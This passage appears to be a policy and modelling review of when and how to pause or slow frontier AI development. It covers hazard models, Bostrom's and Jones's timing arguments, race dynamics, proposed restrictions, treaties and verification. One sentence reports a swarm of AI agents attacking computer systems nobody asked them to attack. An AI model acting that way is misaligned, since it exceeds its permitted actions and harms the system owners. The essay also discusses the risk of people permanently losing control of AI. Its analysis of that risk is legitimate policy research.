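Gan's model includes both kinds of AI risk and lets safety knowledge build up gradually. It covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Gan bases the numbers on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which thinks this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan assumes that half the risk is state risk and that three-quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months, when the systems are most capable.

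The AI Futures Project also thought that if outside assessors limited each company's risk, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that these limits are equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start. He calculates that for such a pause to have that effect, each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of every later hazard.

Twelve months of this research would cut the later hazard to 36 percent of its original level, reducing the cumulative risk from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself would add only 0.018, because the first systems are not very dangerous yet. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

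The benefit of one more month's pause, measured in cumulative risk, is roughly

(share of later hazard removed by a month's research) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still for a month)

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By the sixteenth month it is slightly negative, because the systems in use have become dangerous and little of the hazard that new research could prevent is still to come.

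A later pause can be safer than an early one, because researchers may learn more from stronger systems and methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learned at the start stopped being useful, the best time to begin a twelve-month pause would be just after the ninth month. The chance of catastrophe would then be 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. A late pause also looks better if the danger continues after the 18 months, though Gan assumes in the main calculation that it ends then.

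If safety research achieves nothing, the harm a slowdown does depends on its form. One proposal would limit the share of computing power that developers spend on making AI more capable. In Gan's scenario, a limit that extended the 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making developers use older AI models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the added time would come late, when the systems are dangerous.

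A twelve-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything from it. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so developers would later spend less time at each of the most dangerous levels of AI. But if rushing makes each step more dangerous, the burst of progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

### Promising both low risk and little delay

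A government that wants to slow AI may have to promise both that the danger will stay below some limit and that a rival won't have time to catch up. Gan asks when it can keep both promises. The first caps the hazard rate at 0.049 a month, or roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Without a cap, the hazard rate at the end of the full-speed scenario is 1.20 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than twelve months late.

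Without any safety research, just running the final system would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline.

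Gan's method for keeping them is "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the developer stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the developer needs only an eighth of it, rather than half, to follow that path. The rest still goes to safety.

This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the fitted value, it is 2 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan can neither offer a policy that works nor show that none exists.

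Learn-then-replay would leave customers without service for 30 months. Over five years, they would lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have had. If regulators could be sure that research was at least as productive as the fitted value, a milder version would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent. The method also requires that lessons from weak systems still protect people from strong ones. If half of those lessons stopped working, even the fitted productivity would not be enough.

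A monthly ceiling on the hazard does not by itself keep total risk low. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Gan inferred the figure of 8.3 percent a month from forecasters' judgements, not from observations of research. Researchers can count the flaws they find and fix, but they can't calculate how much each fix lowers the chance of losing control, because they have no record of such losses to work from. If developers slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling, the delay would be 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A government that adopted the rule expecting a one-year delay could therefore need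 a delay of more than four years.

### Who should give up computing power

A developer can do more safety research without slowing AI progress if it takes the computing power from serving customers instead of from the work that makes AI more capable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two choices by how much each lowers risk per unit of service that customers lose.

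The scenario starts with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Moving some from customers to safety doesn't change any development dates, but moving it from capability research delays each new level. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs people's exposure to the systems already in use. In Gan's main case, a unit moved from capability research lowers the hazard 25 percent more overall than a unit moved from customers.

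Taking computing power from capability research can still be worse than taking it from customers, because customers also lose from a delay. They wait longer for better AI and for the computing power that developers free up once they have finished. If customers would get more than 63.5 percent of all computing power at that point, taking it from them now reduces risk with a smaller loss. If they would get less, some should come from capability research too. The threshold changes with the assumptions, especially the starting shares. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power going to something other than paying customers. With shares like those, taking computing power from capability research causes the smaller loss.

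Suppose customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If the developer does more of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent without any delay. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, it would fall to 14 percent. Also cutting capability research, for the same loss to customers, lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. These figures depend on the same unmeasured productivity, but they are a good reason to ask what a delay would achieve that moving computing power to safety work could not.

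### Bostrom's case for people alive now

So far, the aim has been to avoid catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead asks what would be best for people already alive, leaving out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure disease and reverse ageing.

He assumes that people today have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x that it kills everyone, gives a longer life on average than never launching it if

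(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. The table, taken from the version of the paper he posted online, shows the wait that maximizes average remaining life. Each row assumes a different share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

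| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because most of it is soon done. It is often also short when the work is very slow, because people would die during a longer wait that brought little benefit. The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace.

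The results also depend on how much people value years far in the future. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of the risk a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. The best launch date is generally earlier for the old and the sick, who have less time to wait, than for the young and healthy.

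Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, developers are five years from such a system, and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then, or less than a quarter in total. Pausing for 1.3 years once they have the system cuts the remaining risk by almost half. If the initial risk was 50 percent, 1.3 years is also the best length for the pause. If developers could also choose how fast to build the system, they should skip the five years and take only the pause.

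Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. He adds that the pause should be short if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it fails.

Gan's main scenario favours pausing at the start. Gan and Bostrom disagree partly about how dangerous a nearly finished system is. In Bostrom's basic model, the danger from AI comes at launch, so studying the system before then adds none. In Gan's model, a powerful system adds risk every month it runs. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous as launch approaches, and he recommends shorter pauses in that case. The case for waiting until the end to pause therefore depends largely on whether researchers could safely contain such a system.

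Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. It could push the work into secret or military programmes, where there is less oversight. Or it could become permanent, and the apparatus that enforced it could drift towards tyranny. He prefers that a leading developer voluntarily use some of its lead to pause, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He notes, though, that leads are currently only a few months.

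### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly that this argument ignores future generations, whose survival was central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. He also objects that it assumes people want only long and pleasant lives, mostly for themselves, when many people care about what happens after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of human extinction in exchange for living to 1,000.

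Leaving out future generations, as Bostrom's formula does, makes the best launch date much earlier. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 75 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is after about 13 years, at a risk of 19 percent. Someone who wanted only to maximize humanity's chance of survival, with an outside risk of 0.1 percent a year, would wait the 42 years calculated earlier and launch at 0.9 percent. The waits differ mostly because Bostrom counts each person's yearly risk of death, 2.5 percent, which is 25 times the outside risk to humanity.

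In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he was not claiming this view was correct all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also argued that voters and governments care far more about living people than about people in the distant future. Critics answered that this is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct, and pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage as evidence that governments do plan for later generations. Both sides have a point, but the critics' answer shows that Bostrom's numbers are not a guide to what most people want.

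Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone suggests a bold claim but defends only a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that developers should hurry, and the modest one that they should hurry if certain assumptions hold. Bostrom does say plainly that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like advice, and people will probably repeat it without the assumptions.

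Other critics noted that superintelligence is not the only possible way to extend life, and that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would make it better to wait longer. His basic calculations include no outcome worse than death, and adding one would make an early launch less attractive.

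### When to stop using a dangerous AI

In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024; working paper, Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones considers how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small, fixed chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time, keep its gains and face no further risk, so the model has no state risk after stopping.

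A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times average annual consumption. If AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, another year of it brings an expected loss equivalent to 6 percent of consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so society should continue. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, and society should stop when that value reaches ten times annual consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the loss is already 12 percent, so society should stop at once.

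If using AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the best time to stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value in the growth models. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent, and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction.

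In Jones's second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if the AI then raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year.

| γ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth would hardly change the cautious answers. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk would rise only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent if the AI made consumption infinite overnight. Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk much more, because people don't tire of extra years as they do of extra consumption.

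In Jones's model, a society that cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, the risk that society would accept rises above 90 percent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives too. This result assumes that nothing else would ever reduce the death rate so much. If medicine could do the same in a century or two without a dangerous AI, most of the argument for taking such a risk would disappear.

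Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower all these limits.

He also leaves out safety research, and says it may be best to delay using the AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. The original results contained a coding error. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

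## Which AI rules and agreements could shorten or lengthen the dangerous period

Competition makes it harder for AI developers to slow down when they judge the danger too high, because a company that slows down may lose its market to one that doesn't. Rules and agreements are meant to solve this problem, but they can fail by delaying the danger without reducing it.

### Why developers race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

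In the model, firms can expect to gain from AGI, even after counting the risk, only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, AGI has a negative expected value for them, and they race anyway. This can be rational if, for example, three firms compete for a prize worth 30 and the race carries a 30 percent risk of a catastrophe in which each firm would lose 100. Each can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100, or −23. If one firm quits and the risk drops only to 28 percent, that firm can expect −28, so it stays in, even though all three would be better off if nobody raced.

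The best policy therefore depends on the market. Mergers can help because they reduce firms' incentive to rush. A cap on each firm's resources always delays AGI, but it makes AGI safer on one side of the critical size and more dangerous on the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that binding commitments and a cautious public developer can also help in some markets. A regulator would have to know which kind of market it faced, which depends on how firms weigh a catastrophe that nobody has measured.

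Greater danger need not make rivals more careful. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational rivals deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. A developer that holds back can still be killed by a competitor's AI, whereas under nuclear deterrence a country that doesn't attack usually avoids war.

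Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three labs, using the same scenario as in his work on pauses. When the labs compete, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule made every lab devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, and set that share solely to maximize the labs' joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The labs would be better off under the rule, but each would gain by breaking it.

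Under the common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it lowers cumulative risk by at least 0.0025, which matches their loss from getting profits a month later. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers risk by at least 0.083. Most of the difference, 0.075, arises because a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

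Gan set the strength of competition to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the large share of the risk attributed to competition mostly follows from that choice. The comparison of remedies is more useful. In the model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent if arriving early brought no commercial advantage, and to 33 percent if the competition stayed but each lab took into account all the danger from its own research.

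Safety rules that don't limit the speed of AI development help much less than rules that do. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent makes the labs race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race.

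A lab that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule. In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would slow all the labs to the common pace, because none could get ahead. Gan concedes that real publication would come late, omit some private research and help foreign rivals.

People often describe the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this description is wrong because racing endangers the racer too, brings smaller gains than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, each government would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and reliable inspections might be enough to sustain a deal, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a deal would also need penalties for breaking it.

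### Four ways to slow American companies

A useful test for any restriction is to ask what would end it and whether the world would be safer by then. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four restrictions the US government could impose. The group recommends starting with the first, choosing either the second or the third, and working towards the fourth.

| Restriction | How outsiders would check it | What would end or relax it |
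|---|---|---|
| No improvement of the most capable models; all computing power serves customers | Auditors confirm that the customers are real and outside the company | Better rules are ready |
| At least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research | Auditors check the shares; companies publish the safety work | The government changes the shares after measuring progress |
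| AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors look at what each model is working on | The government changes the nine months |
| A ceiling on each company's existential risk, such as 1 percent a month | Outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the risk | A company shows that its next step is safe enough |

The first option does poorly on the test. With all computing power serving customers, companies could do little safety research, so the world might end up with better rules but not much more knowledge. The second option builds that knowledge, and publication removes most of the temptation to cheat, because a company that passed off capability research as safety work would fund the research and then give the results to its competitors.

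The fourth method looks best in theory, since it relaxes only when the danger falls. But it relies completely on assessors, who would need to estimate the small probability of an event that has never happened, under pressure from the companies they judge. In December the group argued against using this method for now. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

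Any American restriction could also end because China catches up. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. A slowdown in America alone can therefore last about a year, whatever the law requires, unless China slows down too. The group thinks an international agreement could last years and perhaps decades.

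### Slowdowns that companies choose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian ones.

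Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning.

On 30 November Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. One limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining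 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leads last only months.

The forecast effects are small:

| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for most office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for most office work |

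These are Lifland's median estimates, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. The training delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. None of these measures would cause a delay close to the year or two that Amodei wanted.

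If a month of safety research achieves as much as Gan assumes, two or three days would lower a 75 percent risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic's delay could still lower the risk by more than that if the six weeks produce security that stops someone from stealing the model. The delay is a mixed case by the test of endings, because Anthropic set a higher standard for the next model but will itself decide when it has met that standard.

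Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost laughably inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption of six more generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

### Limits, halts and bans

Altman and Brockman made OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase. This is the right way to relax the limits, because each increase depends on safeguards being ready rather than on a set date.

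Limits on AI capability are hard to agree on because capability is hard to measure. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, but he offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. The companies have not agreed on any limits.

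The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to cause extinction if anyone builds it soon, wants governments to go much further. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that countries first build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to monitor and restrict AI everywhere. They could then use it to halt the most advanced development for a long time. The off switch is valuable even to people who oppose a halt now, because it would let governments stop later if they saw a reason to. No government has adopted the plan.

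A halt of this kind should end when people know how to build superintelligence safely. Nobody knows whether that will take five years or fifty, and researchers may learn more slowly if they can't study stronger systems. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a middle course in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar has since named a narrower ban on AI that builds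 better AI as a priority for the next Congress. Any later Congress could repeal such a law, and it would bind only American developers until other countries joined.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists the compact's aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. There is no agreed text yet. Like those of the White House accord, these aims do not include a limit on the speed of AI development, so the compact would probably do more to reveal dangers than to delay them. Shared reporting of incidents could make a later limit easier to negotiate.

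### How long a halt would hold

Suppose a halt breaks down at a rate of 5 percent a year and safety researchers need 20 years. The chance that it holds long enough is exp(−0.05 × 20), or about 37 percent.

| Yearly rate of breakdown | Holds 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 10% | 61% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

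For an agreement to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 20 years, its chance of ending each year must be no more than about 0.5 percent. An estimate of 5 percent a year is not overly pessimistic, because the INF Treaty and New START were in force for a combined 46 years before they ended, or one ending for every 23 years in force. But that figure counts only treaties that failed, and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is still in force.

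A halt that breaks down early still gives people some of the time they wanted. If the chance of a breakdown is 5 percent a year, a planned 20-year halt would last 12.6 years on average. Whether that leaves the world safer depends on what has accumulated during the halt.

AI Futures Project calls computing power that an agreement keeps out of AI development "dry tinder". If the agreement collapses, developers can use all of it at once. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every two years during a ten-year halt, developers would have 32 times as many chips when it ended. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the period that would have taken 18 months would take about five. After a four-year halt, it would take about 11. People can also keep inventing better algorithms during a halt, on paper or on small computers, and these would shorten the period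 further.

Society would have much less time to notice mistakes in those five months. That might not matter if ten years of work had solved alignment, but if the work had achieved little, the halt would have made a dangerous transition faster.

Governments could reduce the danger by limiting chip production as well as chip use. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop a country that abandoned the deal from switching on its stockpiled chips. This would remove much of the reward for leaving, but each side would have to trust that the threat to destroy chips was real and that nobody would carry it out by mistake.

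### A ban that nobody could check

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows that a determined government can cheat on a treaty for a long time. It took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons using plague, anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed. Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the treaty, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United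 States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheaters and expose commercial and defence secrets.

Countries have seldom used biological weapons, but this is weak evidence that the ban works. *Information Hazards in AI Races* repeats Ord's point that such weapons are quite likely to infect the people who use them, which may explain the restraint. A government that thinks it can control an AI system would see no such drawback and would also expect great economic gains from cheating, so a ban on AI without verification would probably hold less well than the ban on biological weapons.

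Inspectors need to find a hidden project before it succeeds. If a secret AI programme needed three years and inspectors had a 50 percent chance of finding it each year, they would have an 87.5 percent chance of catching it in time. If their yearly chance were 5 percent, the overall chance would be only 14 percent.

### Checking promises about AI

Inspectors of AI, unlike those of biology, can start by counting chips and data centres. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government penalties, would be enough to check American companies. Whistleblowers alone might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Software could add further proof, since some methods let a company show what a computer has run without revealing the program.

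A government could defeat much of this because it controls the buildings, can tamper with the machines and may have influenced the factories that made them. International checks would therefore need hardware, such as devices on a data centre's network cables that measure traffic between the chips. Another idea is to refit existing data centres so they can run finished models but not train new ones. AI Futures Project says such tools still need rapid development. Without them, a hurried international pause might require countries to switch off most of their advanced chips.

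"Dark compute", meaning chips outside the agreement, is harder still to check, because even a thorough inspection of a declared data centre reveals nothing about undeclared ones. Records of chip sales would help, but only if they began before the chips were widely distributed, which is a good reason to start keeping them now, even without a deal.

Even good inspections might not prevent conflict at the end of an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. A country that can see how close it is to a decisive lead has more reason to rush to get there, and a rival that sees the same thing has more reason to act first. An agreement on the speed of development therefore also needs terms for what happens when a country nears a decisive lead.

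### The case against restriction

Slowing AI would delay cures, slow growth and leave fewer new tools for defence, including defence against other existential risks. Amodei rejects a halt partly for this reason. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, proposes restrictions that would apply only once dangerous kinds of automated AI research crossed set thresholds. Companies would then get incentives to move resources from that research into other work, such as spreading the use of AI. If the danger never came, the rule would do little to delay AI's benefits.

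Amodei's other objection is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead and how easily rivals can steal models. If rivals can steal American models soon after companies train them, racing ahead also improves the rivals' AI, and slowing down to improve security might lengthen the lead. Each month of one-sided restraint shortens the lead by about a month if security is already good. Lifland accepts part of the objection, since he would resume development if China refused a deal and kept racing.

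Restriction also gives power to whoever enforces it. In June 2026, Parekh recalls, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. A government with that power could use it to protect the public or to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project warns that risk assessments are especially open to such abuse because they depend on judgement, whereas a fixed share of computing power applies equally to everyone. However, a fixed share targets risk less precisely.

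A global halt would concentrate power further, because its inspectors would have to monitor every large data centre for as long as it lasted. A race to develop AI would also concentrate power if the winner gained a decisive lead. Dividing the inspectors' authority among rival countries would lower the risk of tyranny but would let one of them block action against itself, as the Soviet Union could under the biological weapons ban.

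*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to restrain AI and says that even limited or temporary success could make a real difference. It also acknowledges that, as people learn more, particular restrictions could turn out not to be worth their drawbacks. Both points favour preparing early and keeping the rules adjustable. AI Futures Project notes that waiting until everyone agrees that a danger point has come may be too late, because AI may by then have passed more dangerous ones.
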